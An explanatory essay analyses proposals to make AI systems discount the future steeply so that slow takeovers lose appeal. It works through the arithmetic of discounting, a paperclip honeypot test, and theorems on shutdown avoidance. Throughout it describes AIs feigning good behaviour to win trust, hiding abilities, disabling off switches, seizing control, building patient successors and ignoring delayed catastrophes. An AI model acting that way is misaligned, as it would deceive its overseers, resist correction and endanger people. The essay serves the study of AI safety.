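# Catastrophes beyond the planning horizon of a steeply discounting AI

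## Discounting, the effective horizon, and the proposal to make an AI impatient

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists do it when they compare money today with money in ten years, and computer scientists build it into learning agents. A few writers on AI safety have proposed using it to make a takeover less likely, meaning an AI gaining lasting control of resources or institutions against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A takeover would probably need long preparation, and the AI would benefit only late. An AI that gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few hours would have little reason to begin one.

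The same weights apply to harms, however, so an AI indifferent to gains next month is also indifferent to any damage it might cause then. Whether the measure makes anyone safer depends largely on how far ahead the AI looks and how long the harm takes to arrive, so the arithmetic of discounting needs explaining first.

### How exponential discounting works

Divide time into steps, which may be seconds, hours or moves in a game. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of an outcome by the same number, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. This number is the discount factor, and its usual symbol is γ (gamma). A reward of size r that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t × r today. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one step later, 81 if it comes two steps later and about 35 after ten. The discount rate is the share of value that each step removes, 1 − γ, or 10%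 in this example. (Computer scientists often say "geometric" for "exponential" here; the two words mean the same thing.)

The half-life is the delay after which an outcome counts half as much. It equals log(1/2) / log γ steps, or 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Half-lives make very different discounters easy to compare, because the weight left after a given number of half-lives is the same at any discount rate. The table gives those weights and converts the delays into clock time for three rates. Two come from the safety proposals below, and the third, 3% a year, is an ordinary figure in finance.

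| Delay | Weight left | Half-life of 1 second | 35% an hour | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 half-life | 1/2 | 1 second | 1.6 hours | 23 years |
| 10 half-lives | about 1/1,000 | 10 seconds | 16 hours | 230 years |
| 100 half-lives | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 100 seconds | 6.7 days | 2,300 years |

A large enough reward ten half-lives away can still attract the agent, but a reward a hundred half-lives away would have to be about 10³⁰ times as large as the one available now.

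An exponential discounter's weight on future steps never reaches zero, so measuring how far ahead it looks requires a threshold. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets one for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. He defines the effective horizon as the shortest span, starting from the present step, that leaves no more than a small fraction ε of the total weight beyond it. For exponential discounting, the share of weight beyond the first k steps is γ^k, so the horizon is log ε / log γ steps, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps.

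People often use a quicker formula, 1/(1−γ), which gives 100 steps for the same agent. This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the total is the same as for an agent that counts 100 steps in full and ignores everything after. But about 37% of the weight lies beyond step 100, so the formula gives the rough scale of the horizon rather than a cutoff. With a discount of 35% an hour, it gives just under three hours, while the 99% horizon is eleven hours.

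Discounting is steep when the effective horizon is short compared with how long the effects of the agent's actions last. A ten-minute horizon is long for a program that plays speed chess but very short for one that manages a reservoir.

Leike's reason for discounting is technical, since a sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite and an agent cannot maximise infinity. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, add that an agent with a 1−γ chance of dying at each step, and no concern for what happens after its death, should discount rewards by a factor of γ per step. They also point out that explicit weights let whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is, an ability the safety proposals depend on.

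### The proposal, in two versions

One version of this proposal appeared on the online forum LessWrong. Its author noted that humans discount the future and that an AI probably will too, and suggested giving the AI a much shorter half-life than ours. The example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. Such an AI might see that a ten-minute phone call would set off a scheme to take over the world and yield an astronomical number of paperclips half a year later. With a short enough half-life, it would skip the call and go on making paperclips in the ordinary way.

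The author suggests giving prototypes a half-life of about one second, based on a rough estimate that a takeover more than a hundred half-lives away would not tempt the AI. The author thinks a finished AI should have a half-life like ours, and that its makers could lengthen the half-life gradually as they grew more confident that it had learned not to kill people.

The forum post *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, whose author disclaims expertise in the field, proposes a discount rate of about 35% an hour for a different purpose, which is to make an AI with bad goals reveal them during testing. Suppose testers give a paperclip-making AI a chance to steal some resources and make ten extra paperclips. If the AI declines, the testers can't conclude that their precautions work, because a patient AI with bad goals might also decline in order to earn the trust that would let it take over the Earth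 next week. At 35% an hour, a whole planet of paperclips next week is worth less to the AI than ten paperclips now, so it steals and the testers learn that its goals are bad. The post also suggests an optional change to the reward, with each further paperclip earning half as much as the one before. Even a universe of paperclips a minute from now would then be worth slightly less than ten paperclips now.

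In this second version, the testers use a steep discount rate to make the test informative. They intend the thefts to happen, in a setting where misbehaviour does little damage. The proposal is therefore more modest than a rule for all AIs, and the safety of the test depends on how much damage an impatient AI can do inside it.

The post lists several weaknesses in its scheme. The scheme needs a way to install chosen values in an AI, which may not exist. An AI that can reach its own clock may set it back indefinitely. An AI this impatient may also find that modelling its programmers or improving its own reasoning brings no quick return, and so may never develop the intelligence that worried the testers. A reader replied that people do not discount the future at anything like this rate, so developers who wanted a useful system would later remove the steep discounting that made the test safe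 and release an AI that differed from the one they had tested.

### Where the short horizon sits

Both proposals build the discount rate into the AI's values. Such an AI gives next month's outcomes little weight when it chooses, even if it can predict them well.

Engineers who train an AI by reinforcement learning also choose a γ, which is easily confused with the discount factor in the AI's own goals. The training algorithm uses this γ to compute how much credit an action earns for later rewards. A low γ favours behaviour that earns reward quickly, but it does not determine what the trained AI values, since an AI with long-term aims may also have reason to seek quick rewards during training.

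There is a similar gap with short training episodes. Training often proceeds in separate runs, but a system that has only ever seen ten-minute runs could still have goals that extend beyond them. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AIs with such goals, the "schemers" of the title, would fake good behaviour during training in order to get power.

A hard cut-off date, like a discount rate, is part of the AI's values, but it removes all value after a set moment instead of shrinking it gradually. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a cut-off for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. At the deadline, the oracle's utility drops to zero and stays there. The post argues that a deception takes time to plan and more time to succeed, so the oracle would gain nothing from a scheme that succeeds only after the deadline. It might even describe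 such a scheme to its keepers if doing so earned it something before then. No reward after the deadline can influence the oracle, whereas a large enough reward at any date can influence an exponential discounter. But an AI with a deadline a year away can still care fully about the whole year. This design also needs a clock that the AI cannot alter, and the post suggests tying it to a physical process such as radioactive decay.

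### Why the curve has to be exponential

A discount curve is of little use if the AI can edit its own program and has a reason to replace the curve. Whether it has such a reason depends on the curve's shape.

People often become less willing to wait for a larger reward as the smaller, earlier one gets closer. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to a reward falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly with delay, produces this pattern. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, work through a case where the weight after t days is 1/(1+t). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can.) On Monday the agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between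 a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 8 to the agent, while the 30 is two days away and worth 10, so the agent prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30, still a day away, is worth 15, so the agent takes the 16.

On Monday the agent can foresee this and dislikes it, which gives it a motive to change its values before Tuesday. Exponential discounting never creates this motive, because the agent's preference between two rewards doesn't change as they get closer. The day before a reward X is due, the agent prefers it to a reward Y that comes one day after X if γX > γ²Y. On the day itself, the condition is X > γY, which is the same inequality divided by γ. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent in this way, if the weights depend only on the delay from the present.

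Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose weights may also change with age. Plans stay consistent exactly when each later set of weights is the original set multiplied by some constant. A fixed deadline meets this condition, but a window that moves along with the agent does not. In their example, the agent counts only the present step and the next one, and the reward on offer grows a little with each step of waiting. At every step the agent plans to wait once more and then collect, so it never collects anything.

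Miller and Yampolskiy also show how a hyperbolic agent could repair itself by replacing the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are worth 8 and 10 as they were on Monday, and the agent waits. This repair is a problem for anyone who wants an impatient AI, because the agent's half-life becomes m + 1 periods and keeps growing. It is one day at the moment of the change and a hundred days after 99 days. Leike finds that the effective horizon also grows in proportion to the agent's age when the weights fall as a power of the date. A hyperbolic discounter that can edit itself may therefore start out short-sighted and become patient without anyone's help.

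It might not do so at once. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons an AI might leave its inconsistent values alone. For example, its designers may have blocked such edits, or it may be concealing its ability to make them until humans can no longer interfere. These two reasons offer little reassurance. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who have a choice to pick consistent preferences, and the forum authors agree.

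A reader of the half-life post doubted that even exponential discounting would last, because they expected a competent AI to treat its impatience as a kind of weakness of will and cure it. The author replied that the discounting would be part of the AI's goals, not a constraint on them. An AI that made itself patient would give up the immediate results it cares about. This seems right, but an AI with no motive to remove its discount rate may still lack a motive to preserve it. A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* says that an impatient AI that writes other AIs would not mind building a patient successor, provided that the successor did the right things in its first five minutes.

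### A device, and the first objections to it

The proposals don't require anyone to believe that next month matters less than today. That belief would be pure time preference, which means counting an outcome for less only because it comes later, not because it is less certain. Most moral philosophers who have discussed pure time preference, including Derek Parfit, reject it. A broken leg will hurt as much in 2050 as it does now, and distance in time alone seems no better a reason to care less about it than distance in space. Small discount rates also compound into conclusions that few people accept. At 1% a year, a million people alive 1,500 years from now together count for about a third as much as one person alive today. Applied to the past, the same rate makes a single death in Tutankhamun's time count for more than the deaths of everyone now living.

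This argument doesn't rule out other reasons for discounting. Money earns interest, later generations may be richer, and some of the people we plan for may never exist. But an AI that halved the value of outcomes with each second of delay would discount far more steeply than these reasons justify. Its makers would be having it value the future in a way they themselves think is wrong, in the hope that it would behave more safely. It would then give almost no weight to anything they value beyond its horizon.

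Readers of both posts saw this at once. One pictured an AI that throws a brick at you because it wants to throw a brick, and doesn't care that the brick will hit your face two seconds later. The commenter acknowledged that a slightly longer delay would make a better example. With a half-life of one second, an injury two seconds away keeps a quarter of its weight, which would be enough to stop an AI that seriously minded hurting people. An injury one minute away keeps about 10⁻¹⁸ of its weight, so hardly any amount of concern for people would be enough to stop the AI.

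A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* points out that the AI would be indifferent to every long-term consequence of its actions, not only to its long-term supply of paperclips. If it found a plan that made a few paperclips immediately and destroyed the universe tomorrow, it would carry out the plan. Such an AI could cause a catastrophe without malice or a long-term scheme, through recklessness, which means accepting serious harm to others or to the future for a near-term gain. Concern for its own future would do little to restrain it, since it discounts that as well. At a discount rate of 35% an hour, an AI that makes a hundred paperclips an hour would trade its entire production from tomorrow onwards for about a hundredth of a paperclip today.

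## What steep discounting takes away from a slow takeover

Steep discounting shrinks the value an AI places on the late reward of a slow takeover, but barely changes the weight it gives the early drawbacks. If the discounting half-life is short enough, the drawbacks outweigh the reward. How short it must be depends on the size of the reward and the length of the wait.

### A hundred half-lives

The half-life proposal estimates the prize for a takeover from the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, which would make about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips at roughly a gram each. It adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed afterwards, giving a prize of about 10³⁰ times the AI's ordinary output. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, a hundred halvings reduce this prize to slightly less than one unit of ordinary output. If the fastest possible takeover needs more than a hundred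 half-lives, the AI does better to carry on with its work.

The estimate is crude, but errors in the size of the prize change it little. A prize R times as large as the alternative is worth less than the alternative once the delay exceeds log₂ R half-lives. Making the prize a million times larger therefore adds only about 20 half-lives to the required delay. A prize of 10⁶⁰ paperclips would be worth less than a single immediate paperclip if it were delayed by about 200 half-lives.

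The length of the half-life matters much more. The one-second half-life suggested for prototypes is far shorter than the author's own story requires. The scheme in that story takes half a year, so any half-life below about 44 hours would be short enough.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that general results about power-seeking are more likely to predict the behavior of AIs that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. But even that much power would be worth almost nothing now to an AI that had to wait a hundred discounting half-lives to get it.

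### The paperclip test, checked

The test in *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* offers an AI ten paperclips now, but accepting them means losing 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips a week later. The result depends on what "a discount rate of 35% an hour" means. It can mean that value is multiplied by 0.65 each hour, though in finance it would usually mean that value is divided by 1.35 each hour.

| | Multiply by 0.65 each hour | Divide by 1.35 each hour |
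|---|---|---|
| Weight left after 168 hours | 3.7 × 10⁻³² | 1.3 × 10⁻²² |
| Present worth of the later prize | 0.00022 paperclips | about 760,000 paperclips |
| What the AI does | steals ten paperclips now | behaves well and waits |
| Longest wait it would accept | 143 hours | 205 hours |

The post uses the first convention. It calculates with 0.65¹⁶⁸ and values one unit of reward an hour from now at 0.65 units today. But it also compares its rate with the few percent a year typical in finance, and a programmer who followed that comparison could easily implement the second convention. At 3% the two conventions give almost the same factor, 0.970 and 0.971. At 35% they differ by 14% each hour, which compounds over a week to a factor of more than three billion.

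The margin is thin even under the convention the post intends. An AI that expected to convert the Earth in five days would value the prize at about 210,000 paperclips today, so it would wait. The post's remedy for faster takeovers is a higher discount rate, but the testers would have to know how fast a takeover could go, and they don't yet know the system's abilities. They would be wiser to leave a very large margin. With a half-life of ten minutes, a week contains about a thousand half-lives, and no plausible mistake about the prize or the convention would change the outcome.

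The post's optional change to the reward, in which each paperclip earns half as much as the one before, is far less fragile. Ten paperclips then earn 1.998 units and an unlimited number earns 2, so a takeover can add at most about 0.1%. A delay of eight seconds cancels that advantage under the first convention, and a delay of twelve seconds does so under the second. Most of the protection comes from the ceiling on the reward, and the discount rate is needed only to offset the small advantage that remains.

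### Why an impatient AI has little reason to pretend

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a standard account of how a badly motivated AI might pass its tests. The AI behaves as its supervisors wish while it expects them to penalise anything else. This earns it high reward in training, which reinforces the bad goals that motivated the behaviour. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

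An AI that behaves well only to win its supervisors' trust gives up whatever it could have gained by misbehaving, and it benefits only after they trust it. An AI with discount factor γ will pretend only if γ^t times the later prize exceeds what it gives up now, where t is the number of steps until the prize arrives. Steep discounting makes the discounted prize tiny when t is large. The AI then has no reason to build trust that it can use only next month, and testers can infer more from what it does today.

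The AI may still have a reason to behave well for the next few hours. The post assumes that the testers will switch the AI off after the theft, but its calculation omits the paperclips the AI would otherwise have gone on to make. If the AI makes x paperclips an hour and is switched off an hour after the theft, the lost production is worth about 1.9x paperclips today, at a discount factor of 0.65 an hour. An AI that makes more than about five paperclips an hour would therefore leave the resources alone. If the testers waited twelve hours before switching it off, the AI would steal unless it normally made more than about 600 an hour. For the test to reveal anything, the bait has to be worth more to the AI than the paperclips it would otherwise make within its horizon, or the testers have to delay the shutdown.

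### Patience and the off switch

An AI planning a takeover would have to deal with the people who can turn it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines a simple case in which an agent can put effort into preventing or causing the press of its shutdown button. His Third Theorem links the amount of effort to the agent's patience.

Time runs in steps, and a number called utility measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. A possible future is a list such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, in which the agent gets 6, then 2, then shuts down. The agent cares only about the utilities and the time of the shutdown, and its preference between two futures does not depend on which others are available. The theorem needs three more conditions. Completeness means that, for any two futures, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent likes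 A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Minimal patience means that in at least one case the agent accepts less utility at an earlier step to get enough more at a later one, and also refuses more utility at the earlier step if that would lower its utility enough at the later one.

The proof compares a future in which minimal patience holds with one that is identical until just before the later step, when the button shuts the agent down. By completeness, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.

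Suppose the agent prefers running to shutting down. Minimal patience implies that it likes some other future even better, one in which it gives up some utility early and gains more later. By transitivity, it also prefers this future to shutting down. It will therefore give up some early utility to keep the button unpressed.

Suppose the agent prefers shutting down to running as before. It also prefers running as before to gaining a little more early and losing a lot later. By transitivity, it prefers shutting down to gaining early and losing later, so it will give up the early gain to make someone press the shutdown button.

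An agent that is indifferent between running and shutting down will make both kinds of sacrifice, depending on which trade is available.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, he argues, it should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. But such an agent will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An exponential discounter would give up at most 101γ facts, which is about 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.1. If the 101 facts came ten steps after the first, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still give up about 91 facts, while one with γ = 0.5 would give up about a tenth of a fact.

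More patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the shutdown button. Thornley regards this as a trade-off, because patience also makes agents useful. An agent without even minimal patience would maximise utility at the next step and ignore everything after it. Since every action begins a new step, he expects that such an agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". He calls training impatient agents a promising avenue, but any degree of impatience makes agents less useful or leaves them somewhat willing to interfere. People would need to ensure that interfering requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

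Steep discounting makes a takeover less attractive to an AI the longer the rewards are delayed. Taking over the world may need months, whereas disabling an off switch may take a moment and protect the next reward. The same discount rate can therefore rule out a takeover but leave disabling the switch attractive.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on a quick takeover. In this model, an AI under human control earns one unit of reward at each step and faces a probability p that people will shut it down for good. It can end this risk by seizing control, which costs C units and also the reward for that step. Seizing control pays if

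C < γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

The first term is the value of uninterrupted reward from the next step onwards, and the second is the value of carrying on under the threat of shutdown. An AI with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1% risk per step would give up at most 48.75 units to seize control. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, the limit is below zero even with a 50% risk, so the AI would not seize control even if C were zero.

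When C is zero, Saklakov's threshold simplifies to γ = 1/(1+√p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, this horizon is 11 steps, while the AI could expect to run for about 100 steps before being shut down. An AI can therefore find the threat worth removing even if its horizon is much shorter than the expected time until shutdown. However, the model assumes that a takeover takes one step and never fails. Each further step of preparation would multiply the payoff by another factor of γ.

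### How many goals lead an AI to avoid shutdown

Thornley and Saklakov start from an agent's preferences and work out what it will do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead ask how many of the goals an agent might have learned in training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with its behaviour in training, and that it then enters a part of the world that shares no states with its training, where it can shut down or carry on.

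If a goal favours shutting down, we can swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly. The swapped goal therefore favours carrying on if visits to that other state, discounted by γ, add up to more than one. Both goals fit the training data equally well because the swap affects only states that the agent never saw. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

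A higher γ lets more distant states pass this test. If the agent can reach a state ten steps later than the shutdown state and then stay there, the discounted visits add up to more than one only when γ is above about 0.835. If it can reach the state as soon as the shutdown state, any γ above zero is enough. Steep discounting therefore rules out the distant states and leaves the nearest ones. If it reduced n from 99 to 3, the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown would fall from 99% to 75%, which is still a large majority. If no states qualify, the theorem makes no prediction.

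### What the theorems may not show

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from either line of argument. Thornley's First Theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that a preference can change when someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when he asks. He argues that a shutdown request likewise gives an AI evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and that an AI that cares about human preferences will distinguish between obeying a request and defying one.

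Part of Thorstad's objection applies to the Third Theorem, though he doesn't discuss it. An agent that dislikes defying requests either cares about something other than utilities and shutdown times, which violates one of the theorem's conditions, or counts defiance as a loss of utility, which gives it more to lose by interfering. Thornley considers training such a dislike into agents and doubts that it would be general or strong enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still mislead the person about to press it, or build a decoy. He adds that patient agents will often give up a lot to find a method their trainers overlooked. An impatient agent would be less willing to do this, because the search takes time.

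The other part of Thorstad's reply is less reassuring if the AI is impatient. Warning such an AI that carrying on may cause a disaster gives it a reason to stop only if the disaster would happen within its planning horizon.

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely, because it implies that experience teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar states. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never encountered one. This seems a strong objection to using n/(n+1) as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal as a simplifying assumption, along with the high discount factor and the complete break from training. If Thorstad is right, fewer AIs would resist shutdown in the first place, so steep discounting would have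 less resistance to prevent.

### When impatience does not prevent a takeover

Steep discounting doesn't protect against a fast takeover. An AI that could copy itself widely and gain control of what it needed within a few half-lives would value the payoff at almost its full amount. Its makers could shorten the half-life again, but that would make the AI less useful, as Thornley describes.

Steep discounting also fails to deter a takeover if the AI gives up nothing by preparing for it. A reader of the half-life proposal pointed out that such an AI would begin the plan anyway, because a prize of 10³⁰ paperclips 200 half-lives away is still worth more than zero, at about 6 × 10⁻³¹ of a paperclip. In Saklakov's "no cost" case, the AI loses a step's reward while it seizes control, so the case doesn't contradict this. If the AI kept that reward, it would gain from seizing control at every γ above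 zero. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown, for example, control would be worth 2 units and carrying on about 1.3. An AI that is waiting for a delivery of wire and has nothing else to do would give up almost nothing by preparing a takeover.

An AI can also accumulate power without any long plan if each step towards it brings a quick enough gain. If buying another machine raises output within minutes, an AI that looks only minutes ahead will keep buying machines, and it may end up controlling a great deal without having set out to. The discount rate offers some protection when the AI has to choose between making paperclips and gaining power. Giving up one step's output to raise all later output by a fraction g is worthwhile only if γ(1+g) is greater than 1. With γ at 0.65 per hour, an hour spent on expansion must raise output by more than 54%. Roughly speaking, the AI's power has to double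 in less than one half-life. But if the same action produces both paperclips and power, the AI gives up nothing, so no discount rate will slow it down.

An impatient AI that does not mind building a patient successor would even choose a patient design if that were slightly quicker to build or slightly more productive at first. The successor would have good reason to perform well in its first few minutes, so the problem of feigned good conduct returns with an AI the testers never examined.

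The strangest exception is a reward that is vast, immediate and extremely unlikely. The same reader imagined an AI that sees a one-in-a-million chance of using a galaxy's resources to send 10³⁰ paperclips back in time. Acquiring the galaxy might take aeons, but the paperclips would arrive now, so the AI would value the chance at 10²⁴ paperclips. The reader suggested hard-coding the belief that time travel is impossible, or capping the reward at ten paperclips, which would reduce the value of the chance to a hundred-thousandth of a paperclip.

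## How delayed and slowly building catastrophes drop out of the calculation

The halving applies to harms as well as rewards, so the AI gives almost no weight to either when they are distant. A single inequality determines how large and how near a disaster the AI will overlook.

### The break-even delay

Suppose an act brings a gain G now and, with probability p, causes a loss L after T steps. An exponential discounter goes ahead when

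G > p·L·γ^T.

If the expected loss pL is larger than the gain G and would come at once, the agent holds back. Each half-life of delay halves the discounted loss, so it equals the gain at a delay of log₂(pL/G) half-lives. If the delay is any longer, the agent goes ahead.

This is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, and it assumes a risk-neutral agent that knows p and L and whose choice affects nothing else. L is the loss as the agent counts it, so an AI with no concern for people counts their deaths as no loss at any delay, unless it needs them for something. Steep discounting matters for an AI that has some concern for people, or that would itself lose something in the disaster.

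With a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, the break-even delay is 6.6 half-lives. Making the loss a million times larger adds only about 20 half-lives, as with the prize for a takeover. The table converts a few cases into clock time.

| Expected loss, as a multiple of the gain | Half-life of 1 second | 35% an hour | Half-life of 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 10 seconds | 16 hours | 10 days |
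| a million | 20 seconds | 32 hours | 20 days |
| a billion | 30 seconds | 48 hours | 30 days |
| a trillion | 40 seconds | 64 hours | 40 days |

Even a strong concern for people gives little protection against delayed catastrophes. A paperclip maker might count each human death as a loss of a million paperclips and discount the future at 35% an hour, the rate proposed in *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*. It would still cause the certain death of all eight billion people for one extra paperclip now, provided the deaths came more than about three and a half days later. Counting each death as a billion paperclips would extend that limit by only 16 hours.

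Discounting shrinks gains and losses at the same rate. An AI that passes up an enormous prize because it is a hundred half-lives away will also accept an equally large loss a hundred half-lives away. Its makers therefore can't choose a discount factor that makes it ignore distant prizes but still avoid equally large and distant losses.

Philosophers have long argued about the same arithmetic at much lower discount rates. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for thousands of years. He writes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he calls outrageous. His figure is a little too high. One death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years if we divide by 1.05 for each year of delay, or about 770 million if we multiply by 0.95.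 His point stands, since a few more decades of delay would bring either number to a billion. For an AI with a half-life of one day, a billion deaths 30 days away count for no more than one death now. At a discount rate of 35% an hour, the same is true of a billion deaths about two days away.

Some people defend discounting on the grounds that distant harms are less certain, but Parfit replies that a harm's probability is separate from its importance. Someone may well invent a cure for radiation sickness over four centuries, which makes the deaths less likely but no less important if they happen. In the inequality above, p already accounts for this uncertainty, and γ^T then shrinks the loss a second time, however certain it is. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit examines six arguments for discounting future welfare and concludes that they could justify a discount rate only as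 a crude rule of thumb.

Some philosophers disagree. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends caring more about people nearer to us in time, as a form of partiality between generations. Even if it is sound, this argument would not justify discounting with a half-life of a day, because the people an AI harms next week belong to the same generations as the people it serves today.

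### A gain inside the horizon and a loss outside it

The most impatient agent isn't always the most reckless one. A small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) shows this. The paper is about learning agents that adjust their horizon to the task, and it uses the example to show how much an agent's choice can depend on the discount factor γ.

The agent must choose between two branches. On the left, it receives 10 immediately. On the right, it receives nothing immediately, 50 a step later and −50 the step after that. Without discounting, the right branch adds up to zero, so the left is better by 10. With discounting, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², and the agent prefers it when this exceeds 10, which is when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The right branch's discounted value is highest at γ = 0.5, where it is 12.5.

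An agent with γ above 0.72 gives the loss enough weight to avoid it. An agent with γ below 0.28 also avoids it, but only because it gives too little weight to the 50 that would come first. An agent with γ between these values gives the gain enough weight to pursue it but discounts the later loss too heavily to be deterred.

Delaying the loss widens this dangerous range. If the −50 arrives ten steps from now instead of two, the agent goes right for any γ between about 0.20 and 0.975. Because an equally large gain comes first, the agent needs an effective horizon of about 40 steps to avoid a loss only ten steps away.

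The safety of the most impatient agents is also fragile, because it depends on the gain being delayed. If the right branch gave a reward of 50 at once and −50 a step later, it would be worth 50 − 50γ, and every agent with γ below 0.8 would take it, including one that considered only the present step.

This complicates the earlier plan to give prototypes a very short half-life and lengthen it as trust grows. At the fork, an AI with γ = 0.2 goes left every time. Its makers might take this as a sign of good values and raise γ to 0.5, and it would then start going right. An AI may behave safely at one half-life only because it has no interest in gains that a slightly more patient AI would pursue.

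### Losses that grow while the agent waits

Some losses get worse the longer nobody deals with them. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, and give the condition under which this growth makes even an impatient agent act. If the agent must take the loss eventually but can choose when, it does best to postpone for as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If the loss never grows faster than that, the agent postpones it forever, which they liken to runaway personal or national debt.

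The agent has a reason to hurry only if the loss doubles in less than one half-life. Suppose the agent's half-life is one day and the loss doubles every two days. After a month, the loss is about 33,000 times as large, but the agent gives it only about a billionth of the weight. On the first day, the agent therefore treats the loss it would face after a month's delay as about 1/33,000 the size of the loss it would face that day.

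An agent does eventually stop postponing a loss if the loss's growth rate keeps rising. Tannira and Bettencourt treat a case in which the growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily, and the agent takes the loss when the growth rate equals its discount rate. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point a day, with continuous compounding, an agent with a half-life of a week takes the loss after about ten days, when it has grown by 63%. An agent with a half-life of a day waits 69 days, and by then the loss is 27 billion times its original size. The difference is so large because the exponent is proportional to the square of the discount rate. Making the half-life seven times shorter multiplies the wait by seven and the logarithm of the growth by 49.

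Dread partly protects people from this. Many people would rather get a painful thing over with, and people often discount losses less steeply than gains. Tannira and Bettencourt explain both tendencies by counting the dread felt while waiting as a harm proportional to the coming loss. With a discount rate of 5% per unit of time and dread of 2.5% of the loss per unit of time, a future loss and the dread of it together always count for at least half as much as the same loss today, however late it comes. An AI with only a discount factor lacks this protection.

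### Why immediate catastrophes count for too little as well

A steeply discounting AI gives nearly full weight to the immediate harm from a catastrophe in the next second, but little weight to most of what the catastrophe would destroy, because most of that lies in the future. Parfit (2017) argues that an end to human history would be likely to be so bad because of what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. An AI with γ = 0.9 and steps of an hour places 99% of its weight on the next two days, so it would treat the end of everything as little more than the loss of those two days.

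A simple model shows how much risk this agent will accept. It earns a reward u at every step. It can now take an extra reward of g·u, where g is a small fraction, but doing so carries a probability p that all rewards stop from the next step onwards. What it stands to lose is its continuation value, the discounted sum of all later rewards, which is γu/(1−γ), or u(H−1) with H = 1/(1−γ). The agent therefore accepts the gamble when

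p < g/(H−1),

which is about g/H when the horizon is long. The model assumes a constant reward and no prospect of recovery.

Suppose g = 1% and two agents with the same goal face the same catastrophe in the next step. The agent with γ = 0.9 accepts any risk below about one in 900. The agent with γ = 0.999999, whose effective horizon is a million steps, refuses any risk above one in 100 million.

The limit is the same if the agent can repeat the gamble at every step, because the extra reward and the extra danger then both last as long as the agent survives, and their effects cancel exactly. So an agent with γ = 0.9 that can earn 1% more by taking a one in 1,000 risk will take it every time. It has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, about six weeks if a step is an hour, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. If the patient agent takes the largest risk it would accept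 at every step, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of meeting the catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

A patient AI that cares only about paperclips still wants its factories to exist next year, so it has reasons to avoid a nuclear war or a ruined power grid even without good values. Steep discounting weakens those reasons along with its reasons to attempt a takeover.

The same thing happens to an AI that aims for human welfare but discounts it. Suppose each person's welfare is constant, and the AI tries to maximise the total, discounted with a half-life of one day. A painless death removes all of a person's later welfare, which the AI values at 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, days' worth. Someone with 40 years left actually loses about 10,000 times that much.

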